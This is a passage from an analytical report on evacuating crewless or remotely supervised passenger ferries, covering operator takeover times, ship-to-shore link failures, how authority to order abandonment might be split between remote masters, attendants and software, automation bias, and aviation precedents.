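A master who has been watching a fire develop can decide at once, but one who has just heard the alarm first needs to find out what is happening. This takeover time leaves less time for the evacuation.

The best available figures come from conventional ships. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, September 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The researchers argue that, to the master, a conventional ship is a kind of autonomous system that runs by itself until somebody asks for help. Thirty-eight of the masters had received emergency calls, about 11 each over their careers. They said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency, compared with 6.1 minutes for a routine call.

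| Average, in minutes | Time to take over | Time available to avert the danger | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Although the average response time was shorter, a few masters said they could need as long as 10 minutes in an emergency, which is more than the average time available in the most stressful cases. Long experience made no difference to their answers.

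The respondents gave these times from memory, and only 37 of the 47 answered every question. Most of the calls concerned collisions, technical faults or weather. Fire came up only when the researchers asked about the most stressful call. "Time available" here means time to avert the danger, which may run out long before people have to leave the ship.

Even if the figures are right, they apply only partly to a control room. A remote operator doesn't have to run up from a cabin, which should save time. But a master arriving on the bridge has an officer there to explain the problem. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and 11 found the alarms no help at all. The master of a crewless ship would at first have only alarms and screens to go on, and may have been busy with another ship a minute earlier.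 It is therefore reasonable to start testing with three minutes, but designing a system around that figure would be risky.

A three-minute delay matters more in some emergencies than in others. On the Costa Concordia it would have made little difference, because the general alarm came 48 minutes after the impact. On the Sewol, people had perhaps 17 minutes before they could hardly move, and a three-minute delay would have taken nearly a fifth of that time.

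*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) measured how well 32 participants took control of a vessel in a simulator. Each participant intervened twice, once when the automation handed over control and once when they had to spot the problem themselves. They did worse when they had 20 seconds to act instead of 60, and when they had no decision-support system. Monitoring for 30 minutes instead of five affected how bored they were but had only a minor effect on performance, though half an hour is much shorter than a night shift. Gamers did no better or worse than trained navigators. This result is relevant to steering, but it isn't evidence that a gamer could judge when to abandon a ship.

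Automation also tends to hand over control when the situation is hardest to manage. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the flight system handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their instruments. A fire could put a remote master in the same position by destroying the sensors that both the software and the master need. Porathe proposes a special display that opens with the alarm and shows only what the operator needs for decisions in the next one to ten minutes. He points out that this depends on the software diagnosing the problem correctly, and that if it is wrong, the operator loses time reading about the wrong problem. He had not tested the design on users.

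### One operator, several ships

A control centre saves little money if every ship needs its own master there. Park, Johnsen and colleagues, who reviewed plans for a centre to serve Estelle, say the aim is to manage multiple vessels with fewer human supervisors. This is still at an early stage. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a Norwegian centre supervised three ships at once for the first time: the container ship Yara Birkeland and two vessels belonging to the grocery group ASKO.

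Designers have considered larger numbers of ships per operator. The MUNIN project suggested six, with the operator looking at each ship for five minutes and then monitoring all six together for half an hour. Each ship would therefore get five minutes of close attention an hour, and anything that went wrong in the other 55 would have to trigger an alarm. Arholm notes that the project's report doesn't explain the choice of six.

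Christensen and colleagues asked five participants to each play a captain ashore in charge of ten ferries. Each participant had to watch one ferry that had developed a problem and take control if necessary. A real experimental boat in a sheltered harbour stood in for that ferry. The trial was meant to improve the interface, and the other nine ferries needed no attention, so it can't show whether anyone could manage ten.

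Experiments that varied the number of ships suggest a lower limit. Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse supervising three vessels than one. Arholm divided 13 people into groups that watched one, three or six simulated vessels. Those with three or six felt less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload. His groups had only about four people each and used an early version of the interface, so his results can't establish a maximum number of vessels, but they agree with the larger experiment.

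How often two ships need help at once depends on whether their problems share a cause. Suppose each ferry needs an hour of the operator's full attention once in every 1,000 hours. If the problems are unrelated, the chance that another ferry needs help at some point during that hour is about 0.4% with three ferries and 1.8% with ten. But a storm, a faulty software update or a cyberattack could affect all ten at once, and the centre would then need ten people who could each take over a ship. Even when only one ship is in trouble, somebody else has to look after the other nine.

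Operators who supervise more ships also get less practice at handling any of them. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects operators who rarely intervene to lose their skills and their feel for how a ship behaves. A remote master who has to judge a sluggish roll may not have felt one for years.

### When the emergency cuts the link

A link that works almost all the time can still fail in an emergency, because the damage to the ship may also cut the link. Suppose a ferry's link works 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about nine hours a year. If outages were unrelated to emergencies, the link would be down at the start of about one emergency in 1,000. But if the emergency itself cuts the link in one case out of five, the master ashore loses contact in about 200 out of 1,000, and even years of records from normal days would not reveal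 that risk.

Damage to the ship can cut off the information that the commander ashore relies on. In a blackout like the one on Costa Concordia, the modem, cameras and network all stop unless they have batteries or emergency power. A fire can burn through the cables between the sensors and the antenna, and a second antenna doesn't help if its cable runs through the same compartment.

A list can also cut off a satellite link. If the satellite is 15 degrees above the horizon and the ship leans 20 degrees away from it, the satellite is five degrees below the level of the deck, and the ship's own structure may block the signal. The link could therefore fail at about the angle where the crew can no longer count on launching the lifeboats.

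A signal takes about half a second to travel to a ship and back through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up, plus the time needed to process the video. This delay makes it difficult to steer alongside a person in the water, but hardly affects the decision whether to abandon ship. An overloaded link that delivers pictures a minute late is more dangerous, especially if the screen doesn't show how old they are.

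In a cyberattack, the link may appear to work normally. If an attacker blocks it, the master at least knows that something is wrong. But an attacker who feeds false readings to the control room could make the ship appear dry and level while it is flooding, or trigger an unnecessary evacuation.

Risk analysts have paid little attention to the link between ship and shore. Neurohr and colleagues cite one review in which only one hazard analysis method explicitly accounted for communication between the two, and another in which only two studies did. The Stockholm exercise did not fully test a lost link either, because the operator who "lost control" of the drifting ferry could still drop its anchor remotely.

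### A silent ship is not necessarily a lost ship

When a ferry's link to shore fails, the master ashore can't tell whether a modem has broken or the ship is sinking. Suppose harmless faults cut the link on one crossing in 1,000, and an emergency serious enough to cut it happens on one crossing in a million. Then only about one in 1,000 ferries that lose the link would be in serious trouble.

A fire alarm just before the silence would make a real emergency much more likely. Suppose false fire alarms also occur on one crossing in 1,000. A false alarm and a harmless fault will then coincide on about one crossing in a million, about as often as a real emergency occurs. If a real emergency always sets off the alarm first, the chance that the ferry is in serious trouble is now about 50%. Control room staff who treat every outage as a technical fault would overlook this risk.

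Other sources can help settle the matter. Ships broadcast their position by radio through the AIS system, and other vessels and coastal stations can pick up the signal. A nearby boat can go and look, and passengers have phones. In both the Costa Concordia and Sewol disasters, the emergency services first heard from a passenger or a passenger's family.

Porathe suggests keeping a copy of the ship's software in the control room and feeding it the same data as the original. During a short interruption, the copy could keep estimating where the ship is and what the original is doing. He warns that the estimate soon becomes obsolete. It could also mislead the master, because a copy that had no data about a fire on board would still show a ship with no fire.

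While the link is down, a master ashore can't order anyone to leave or stay, so whoever or whatever is aboard has to act alone. The master can still send help. Like mustering early, sending a rescue boat unnecessarily does little harm, so the threshold for sending one should be far lower than the threshold for abandoning ship.

### Looking after passengers without a crew

Even when a correct order reaches the ship, people still have to carry it out. Holte and Wennersberg studied a planned harbour ferry for up to 99 passengers and a fast ferry for 147, both in sheltered water. Small passenger ships like these often need as many people for emergencies as for ordinary operation, so automating the steering doesn't by itself allow a smaller crew.

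The researchers judged that machines can detect a fire or flooding, set off the alarm, release the extinguishing system, and notify the passengers and the emergency services. They rated several other tasks as difficult to automate, including fighting a small fire in the passenger area, controlling a crowd, and attending to people who are anxious or in shock. They concluded that such ferries would still need safety crew in 2026 or 2027. That has held for Estelle, which normally carries one operator. Its firefighting system below deck still can't be activated from ashore.

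Unlike a harbour ferry, a crewless overnight ferry would have to wake its passengers in an emergency. Lights and loudspeakers can wake most of them, but not some who are deaf, drunk or already overcome by smoke. On a conventional ship, a crew member opens the cabin door to check on them.

Participants in the Stockholm exercise expected passengers to want direct contact with the control room for guidance and reassurance. They thought a voice would help a great deal and video of the operator even more. The first message should say that someone knows about the emergency and that help is coming, because this may not be obvious without a crew. A recording could deliver it in several languages while the operator deals with the fire. These suggestions are sensible, but the passengers in the exercise were briefed researchers, so nobody has shown that these suggestions would work on frightened members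 of the public.

Counting the people aboard is difficult because a city ferry has no passenger list. If the cameras show 23 people and 24 may have boarded, the fire service has to decide whether to send divers to look for someone who may never have been aboard. The exercise avoided this problem by assuming that the operator had an accurate count. Costa and colleagues suggest automatic headcounts, or checking the video afterwards.

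Passengers can do some of the crew's work. In the exercise a "passenger" threw the lifebuoy, and in the earlier drills someone playing a passenger kept pointing at the casualty while the operator manoeuvred. Bram and colleagues found this effective but hard to rely on as standard practice. Talking passengers through a task also gives the operator another conversation to manage. Nobody in either study had to treat an injured passenger or move someone who couldn't walk. On a crewless ferry, other passengers would have to do those jobs until rescuers arrived.

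People in the industry expect technology to eventually take over much of the work of evacuating a ship. For *Autonomous Shipping* (2019), the marine engineers' institute IMarEST polled a small panel, mostly crewing and ship managers, about evacuating cargo ships. Of those who voted, 62% expected a high reliance on human skills in 2030, and 79% expected supervision from ashore or full automation in 2050. These were opinions, not forecasts based on trials, and they concerned trained crews, who are much easier to evacuate than the public.

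### Rafts, rescue boats and the nearest quay

There is little evidence that liferafts that launch themselves could substitute for a crew. Bram and colleagues mention automated rescue rafts only as an idea to investigate. Holte and Wennersberg think releasing a raft is fairly simple with new equipment, but that it is difficult to choose when to release it and on which side of the ship. They say this choice depends on wind, waves, list, fire and smoke, and requires training and experience. A master ashore could make it if the cameras still worked. The passengers would then have to board the raft, free it from the ship and get clear without anyone to show them how.

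Rescue by boat takes time even in the middle of a city. The Stockholm firefighters estimated that they could reach Estelle in about 15 minutes, or up to 45 if their units were busy. Sweden's volunteer sea rescue society would need about 15 minutes to mobilise, then another seven or so to cover six or seven kilometres at 30 knots. Until someone arrives, passengers in toxic battery smoke can rely only on what is on board.

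The firefighters would also find no crew aboard to help them. Their normal team of three might have to do the crew's jobs as well as their own. To get aboard Estelle, they had to jump onto a ledge and open a gate. Both ends of the ferry look alike, so people can easily misunderstand instructions about the bow or the stern. One firefighter said, "We are not mariners to a 100 percent", and doubted that all firefighters would be comfortable using a computer screen, even with guidance. The firefighters asked for handholds, fenders all round the hull and a simple panel with a few buttons for critical actions, standard across all autonomous ferries.

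In the exercise, the passengers boarded the rescue craft, but the assumptions were favourable. The operator could set off the fire suppression remotely, which the real system doesn't allow, and the suppression put out the fire before the firefighters arrived. The result is better evidence of how a control room and a fire service can work together than of whether people would survive a fire that kept burning.

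On a short crossing, the ferry itself may be the best survival craft. The Stockholm operator saw liferafts as a last resort in city traffic because the shore is always closer, and going there is faster and safer. The harbour ferry that Holte and Wennersberg studied would cover its 550-metre route in less than four minutes at five knots, well before a rescue boat could reach it. This works only while the ferry can move. In case one could not, the operator suggested running two ferries in tandem so that each could rescue the other's passengers, but thought regulators were unlikely to accept this because both would always have to be in service.

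None of these solutions extends easily to longer routes. *Hazards and Risks of Automated Passenger Ferry Operations in Norway* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2022) covers one ferry service for up to 25 people near the shore and another for up to 130 on a 16-kilometre fjord crossing. In the middle of that fjord, the quay is more than a few minutes away, and a boat with a crew of three can't do much for 130 people. In *SPECTRUM*, the Swedish research institute RISE asked whether anyone can guarantee an evacuation with a reduced crew or none. It began with coastal traffic because the voyages are short, the water is fairly protected and the crews are already small. The exercises on Estelle took place in even easier conditions, so they offer little support for taking the crew off a larger ferry or one further from land.

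## How could authority be divided between crew, shore and software?

If a master ashore loses the link to a burning ferry, they can't order anyone off it. What happens next depends on the company's earlier decisions, including whether software aboard may give the order, how long it waits before doing so, and what the passengers know about leaving on their own.

Engineers have classified ways of dividing authority between people and computers since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published a scale of automation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes the scale's ten levels, which run from fully manual work to full computer control. A single level can't describe an evacuation, though, because a company might let software order the muster while a person keeps the authority to order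 the ship abandoned.

### Five schemes

Under an advice scheme, software assesses the danger and recommends an action, and a person decides. This works best when a qualified person is already watching and the emergency develops slowly, as most flooding does. That person can add information the sensors miss. The scheme typically fails when the person is late, out of contact or unwilling, so no decision is made. The master of the Costa Concordia resisted his own officers and could also have resisted a recommendation from software.

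Under a veto scheme, software announces that it will order people to abandon ship and does so unless a person stops it within a set time. This helps when a master is reluctant to give the order, because the master only has to let it go ahead. The scheme fails when the time runs out before the person understands the situation.

A muster-first scheme lets software order only the steps that people can reverse, such as sounding the alarm, sending passengers to the open deck and calling rescuers. A person must order abandonment. A false alarm then does little harm, and in a real fire the passengers are ready early. But they may be left waiting beside the liferafts if nobody is available to give the order to board.

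Under a backup scheme, a person decides as long as one can be reached, and software takes over if nobody responds by a deadline or the link fails. This suits emergencies that cut communications, such as a fire that burns through the antenna cable. But the software can't easily distinguish a broken modem from an absent commander, so a false alarm during an ordinary outage could put people in a raft unnecessarily.

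Under a software-only scheme, software gives the order to abandon ship and nobody can stop it. This is the fastest arrangement, and it would work best in a sudden, unmistakable fire that leaves no time for a person to respond. However, if the software misdiagnosed the situation, it would launch a raft without any human check. The MASS Code, on its most natural reading, rules this scheme out, because a human master should be able to override the software.

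### A fire with 12 passengers aboard

Suppose a crewless electric ferry is carrying 12 passengers across a harbour. The passengers are in a closed cabin, and a raft is on the open foredeck. At 0 seconds a detector picks up a battery fire, which stops the motors, so the ferry can't reach the quay. The operator ashore acknowledges the alarm immediately but needs 150 seconds to be ready to decide, a little less than the average takeover time that master mariners reported. The link to shore fails at 120 seconds, and the cabin becomes unsafe at 240 seconds.

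The software identifies the fire correctly at once. The veto window is 60 seconds, and under the backup scheme the software waits 30 seconds after losing the link. These times are illustrative.

| Scheme | Passengers told to leave the cabin | Passengers told to abandon the ferry | Time left to leave the cabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Never | Never | None |
| Veto | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 180 seconds |
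| Muster-first | 0 seconds | Never | 240 seconds |
| Backup | 150 seconds | 150 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Software-only | 0 seconds | 0 seconds | 240 seconds |

Under the advice scheme, the operator loses the means to send the right order 30 seconds before being ready to give it. Under the muster-first scheme, people leave the cabin immediately but remain on a burning ferry. They might be safe until a rescue boat arrives if the muster point is on an open deck upwind of the smoke, but they might not be if it is indoors.

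The backup scheme leaves 90 seconds. That is enough if 12 people can get out in a minute and too little if they need two. It does have a useful property, which is that the order can't come much later wherever the link fails. If the link lasts until 150 seconds, the operator gives the order. If it fails at 149, the software gives the order at 179. A designer can therefore plan for an order within three minutes, provided the operator decides as soon as possible and the software has a similar deadline for an operator who stays silent. (A link that fails after 10 seconds produces an order at 40, much sooner than a link that works.)

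Now suppose there is no fire and the detector is faulty. The operator again needs 150 seconds to work this out. The result depends on whether the link survives, and one electrical fault could both set off the detector and cut the link.

| Scheme | False alarm, link working | False alarm, link fails at 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | No order | No order |
| Veto | Needless abandonment at 60 seconds | Needless abandonment at 60 seconds |
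| Muster-first | Needless muster, which the operator ends at 150 seconds | Needless muster, which nobody ashore can end |
| Backup | No order | Needless abandonment at 150 seconds |
| Software-only | Needless abandonment at 0 seconds | Needless abandonment at 0 seconds |

The 60-second veto has no effect in either event, because the operator isn't ready until 90 seconds after the veto window closes. In practice, the scheme is software-only with a one-minute delay. A 160-second window would let the operator stop the false alarm while the link worked, but in the real fire the order would then come at 160 seconds, later than under the backup scheme.

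In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren gives a standard for judging such arrangements: real authority, awareness of the situation, time, and a genuine ability to intervene. The operator with a 60-second veto meets only the first of these requirements.

How much the needless evacuations matter depends on how many alarms are genuine. Suppose one alarm in 100 is a real fire, and take the earlier reference figures of a 1% risk of death in an evacuation and 50% for people who stay until it is too late. Over 100 alarms, the veto and software-only schemes evacuate all 12 people every time, for 12 expected deaths. The advice scheme evacuates nobody, for six expected deaths, all in the real fire. If one of the false alarms coincides with a lost link, the backup scheme evacuates the ferry twice, for about 0.24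 expected deaths, provided 90 seconds is enough to get out. If it isn't, about six deaths are expected, which is no better than the advice scheme.

The muster-first scheme is missing from this comparison because its result depends on how dangerous the deck is. A company could also combine it with the backup scheme, so that passengers would leave the cabin at 0 seconds and the software would order them into the raft at 150 seconds if the link was down.

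### Trusting the software too much, or too little

All of these schemes except software-only rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or the lack of a warning without checking enough, makes people worse at this than they expect.

The best-known case at sea is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Nantucket in June 1995 with about 1,500 people aboard. The cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda, and the receiver switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The officers followed the displayed position for more than a day without noticing, and the ship was about 17 nautical miles off course when it grounded. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system among the causes. No alarm had alerted them to the problem, and they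 took that to mean nothing was wrong.

The same thing could happen in a control room. Porathe points out that if the software hasn't detected a problem, no warning appears and the emergency display doesn't open. An operator monitoring several ferries would then have no reason to check the one with smoke in its battery room.

People also ignore correct warnings. Porathe mentions accidents in which the electronic chart had all the information needed to show that a ship was heading for a shoal, but the officer on watch was asleep, drunk or not paying attention.

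The two errors can combine so that a human check misses more emergencies than the software alone. Suppose 100 emergencies require abandonment, the software misses 10 of them, and a person judging each case independently would miss two in every 10. Together they would miss only two of the 100. But if the person accepts the absence of a warning without checking half the time, they would miss six. If the person also rejects one in 10 correct warnings, they would miss another nine, for a total of 15, compared with 10 for the software alone. The person would still stop some needless evacuations, which could outweigh the five extra misses, but nobody has measured these rates for abandonment.

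*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed maritime professionals about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. They were generally positive about the technology and valued its support, but they worried about its reliability, about relying on it too much and about losing their own expertise. Their trust varied little between scenarios, which is appropriate only if the assistant is equally good in all of them. A questionnaire can't show whether they would notice a bad recommendation during a night watch.

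### Explanations and time pressure

An explanation could help an operator decide when to believe the software. Zhang and Xu's review recommends that systems present their decisions, the reasons for them and the alternatives. It also reports that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when there is least time to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when, although that estimate could also be wrong.

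There is little evidence that explanations improve decisions at sea. In the 2026 survey, ratings of the explanations varied more between scenarios than trust did, so an explanation that works in one situation may not work in another. Christensen and colleagues tested a shore control station that displayed an AI explanation on screen. The hazard was a diver's flag on a buoy, which participants could spot on camera or infer from the explanation, and they were to steer for the nearest dock if necessary. There were only five participants, three of whom had never driven a boat, so we can't tell from the test whether the explanation led anyone to a better decision.

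The kind of explanation the software gives probably matters a great deal. One of Porathe's sketches shows a planned turn with a certainty index of 98. The operator can see the software's confidence level from that figure but has no way to check it. "Two heat detectors above 90 degrees, smoke on camera 3, no reading from the battery room" takes longer to read, but the operator can look at camera 3 and can see what information the software lacks. A fluent explanation of a wrong diagnosis could be worse than none, since it gives a hurried operator a reason to stop looking.

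In a randomised experiment on time pressure, Veitch and colleagues found that people did worse with 20 seconds to act than with 60. The veto window on the imaginary ferry is also 60 seconds, but the participants were already monitoring the vessel and had to steer it, which is simpler than judging whether strangers should get into a raft. Participants also did worse without decision support, which is evidence for giving operators advice. The experiment did not vary whether the support was right, so it provides little evidence about how well operators would catch bad advice.

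To deal with the shortage of time, Porathe proposes an on-screen countdown, after which the software takes an action it has already described. The software may also start on its recommended plan at once and let the operator overrule it, so that it never hands the ship to someone who isn't ready. This is sensible for a change of course, which a later order can correct, but if the software started an evacuation this way, people would already be climbing into a liferaft by the time the operator overruled it. Porathe leaves open whether the person or the software should have the final say.

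### Two precedents from aviation

Aviation has already given software priority over people in two kinds of emergency. The first case followed a mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height when a controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb, but they continued to descend. TCAS on the cargo plane instructed its crew to descend, and they did. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

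The controller was working alone and did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. International rules at the time were not clear enough about which instruction should prevail. Aviation authorities later made it explicit that pilots are to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

TCAS has priority over the controller largely because the units in the two aircraft communicate and choose opposite directions. If one crew obeys its unit and the other obeys the controller, the aircraft can end up flying into each other, even if each instruction is good by itself. The lesson for ships is that everyone must know before an emergency whose instruction counts, though the example doesn't prove that software should outrank a person who is far away.

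In the second precedent, the software goes further and takes the controls. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with automatic ground-collision avoidance. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a trainee who had lost consciousness in a turn. The pilot can override it. It acts so late that a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up already, which keeps unwanted interventions rare. This matters because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

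A backup scheme on a ferry could use the same principle and wait to act until the last moment at which people can still get out. If the cabin becomes unsafe at 240 seconds and leaving it takes 60, that moment is at 180 seconds. It is harder to calculate than for an F-16, because engineers know how long the aircraft takes to pull up, whereas 12 passengers might need 40 seconds or three minutes to leave. The spread of smoke also can't be read from a stored map, as terrain can.

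Both aviation tasks are much narrower than abandoning ship. The danger is a collision with an object whose position is known fairly accurately. The remedy is a single manoeuvre, such as a pull-up, that lasts seconds, carries little risk and leaves the aircraft flying. Engineers can rehearse it thousands of times and easily see whether it worked. Abandoning ship is dangerous, hard to reverse and dependent on everyone's cooperation. The muster is the part of an evacuation that most resembles a pull-up.

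### When ship and shore disagree

If the master is aboard, the master has the final say and people ashore can only advise. Authority is harder to assign on a ferry with one attendant aboard and its master in a control room ashore. The attendant may smell smoke and want everyone off, while the master sees normal temperature readings and wants them to wait.

The IMO's MASS Code doesn't apply to ferries, but it is a useful guide to part of this problem. Under the Code, it should be impossible to control a ship from more than one location at the same time, and indicators on board and ashore should show which location has control. But this provision covers only the ship's controls. An attendant, a master on a loudspeaker, a recorded message and a firefighter boarding the ship could still give passengers different instructions. The company therefore also has to assign authority for instructing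 passengers.

A workable rule is that anyone may start a reversible step, but only the master may cancel it. For example, the attendant can call the muster without asking permission, because little is lost if the smoke turns out to be harmless.

Whether an attendant should be able to overrule the master and order abandonment depends on how dangerous it is to leave the ferry. In a sheltered harbour with rescue boats alongside, the illustrative threshold for leaving was a 0.5% chance of losing the ferry. If the attendant can smell burning, the risk is probably above that, so it makes sense to let them order everyone off over the master's objection. In a storm the threshold was 10%, and a frightened attendant who overruled the master could do great harm, so the attendant should need the master's agreement while the link works. In either case, the master should be able to pass on a specific warning,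 such as that the raft is on the burning side, without this counting as an order to stay.

When a lost link returns, the operator may disagree with an order the software has already given. Suppose the software orders the 12 passengers off at 150 seconds and the link returns at 170, with five of them in the raft. The operator now suspects a false alarm, but calling them back could leave people straddling the gap between ship and raft. It would be safer if the operator could cancel the order only until the first person boards, and after that helped complete the evacuation. It should also be clear at both ends of the link that authority passed to the software while the link was down. Otherwise the operator may give an order on the assumption that nothing has happened.

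### Leaving without an order

Obedient passengers on the Sewol stayed in their cabins and drowned, while some on the Costa Concordia climbed into lifeboats without waiting to be told. A company running a ferry without crew can't prevent passengers from acting on their own, and it shouldn't want to, because in the example above the advice scheme saves nobody unless they do.

Passengers may also know more than the operator. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of remotely operated road vehicles, suggests involving them because they can describe things the operator can't see and aren't affected by delays in the link. It adds that children and people who are ill or drunk may not make safe decisions. A bad decision to get out could be more dangerous on a ferry than in a car, because the passenger may end up in the water.

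It therefore helps to have separate rules for leaving the cabin and leaving the ferry. Anyone should be free to go out on deck at any time, and the doors should open from inside without electrical power or approval from the software. Before departure, the company can tell passengers to put on lifejackets and launch the raft together if there is smoke or rising water and they have had no instruction for a minute. A passenger who panics could still launch the raft with two people in it and leave 10 behind. A cover that takes two people to open would reduce that risk, but it would also delay a passenger who was the only one able to act.

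Standing instructions have to be on the ferry before the link to shore fails. Ma and colleagues plan to store guidance in advance at key points around a ship and combine central decisions with advice on people's own phones. A phone could show the way to the raft without contact with shore. It could also show an outdated route that leads through smoke, so it would be sensible to have a printed sign as well.

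### Setting and testing the default

All five schemes have a default, which is what happens if nobody acts. Under the advice scheme, people stay aboard. In the ferry fire this is the most dangerous outcome, though it may look neutral because no one chose it.

A company that has specified a fallback state for its ship must still choose a default for the people aboard. Porathe argues that a ship that loses contact should do whatever carries the least risk where it is. It might hold its course in an empty ocean, but in the English Channel it might leave the traffic lane and stop or anchor.

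The IMO Code already contains one default that resembles the muster-first scheme. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. The Code sets no time limit for acknowledgement, so someone has to choose one. Rajabally and Wylie explain in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea* why it may be hard to identify who that is. Traditionally, the supplier shows that a system is safe to operate, and the user makes sure that people operate it safely. A 30-second delay built into software falls under both responsibilities. The flag state or national authority should require one named person at the operating company to approve the delay, with the supplier's evidence attached.

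Rajabally and Wylie also describe RBAT, a risk assessment method developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency. Analysts list every action that controls the ship, who or what performs it, and who supervises it. For each action, they ask what would follow if it went wrong, for example by coming too early, then rate the worst outcome and the strength of the safeguards. They don't have to estimate how likely the failure is, which helps because failure rates for software are very hard to establish. But without likelihoods, RBAT can't settle whether software should wait 30 or 90 seconds before ordering people off, because that depends on how often false alarms and real fires coincide with a lost link.

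Testing can provide some of the missing figures. A company can cut the link during drills, with trained staff as passengers, and check that the order to abandon ship comes when it should. If 300 varied tests produce no failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

False orders are harder to rule out. The software could run silently on normal crossings and record each occasion when it would have ordered people off. Even if it recorded none on a ferry making 10 crossings a day, or 3,650 in a year, the true rate could still be as high as three a year at the same level of confidence. If ten such ferries ran the same software for a year and recorded none, that upper limit would fall to about one every three years per ferry.

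The tests also need repeating when the arrangement changes. The IMO text gives the example of a control centre that was approved for one ship and then takes on a second, which may mean reviewing the original assumptions. On the imaginary ferry, the operator's 150 seconds could easily become 200, and a veto window or deadline based on the old figure would then be wrong.

### What to record

To reconstruct the ferry fire, an investigator would need a record of the sensor readings, the software's estimate, what the operator's screen showed, when the alarm sounded and when the operator acknowledged it. The record should also show when the ship and the shore centre each detected that the link had failed, when authority passed to the software, and which message each loudspeaker played. It should include the software version and the settings, including the abandonment threshold and the delay. The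 clocks on board and ashore have to agree to within a second or so, because a 30-second error would change who appears to have been in command.

The Code sets only a general standard for such logs, though it calls for ways to protect them during an incident. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), submitted to the IMO before it adopted the text, proposed that navigation systems automatically store the time of every degraded state and fallback response, both on board and at the control centre. The adopted navigation chapter does not include this, but a company could do it anyway. Keeping two copies is particularly useful in a fire, since the record ashore stops when the link fails and the one on board may burn.

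Routine events should be treated the same way. Whenever an operator vetoes an order, cancels a muster or overrides a recommendation, reviewers can later use the log to check whether the operator or the software was right. These cases will be far more common than real abandonments, and reviewing them is the only practical way to find out whether a particular operator has stopped checking the software or stopped believing it.
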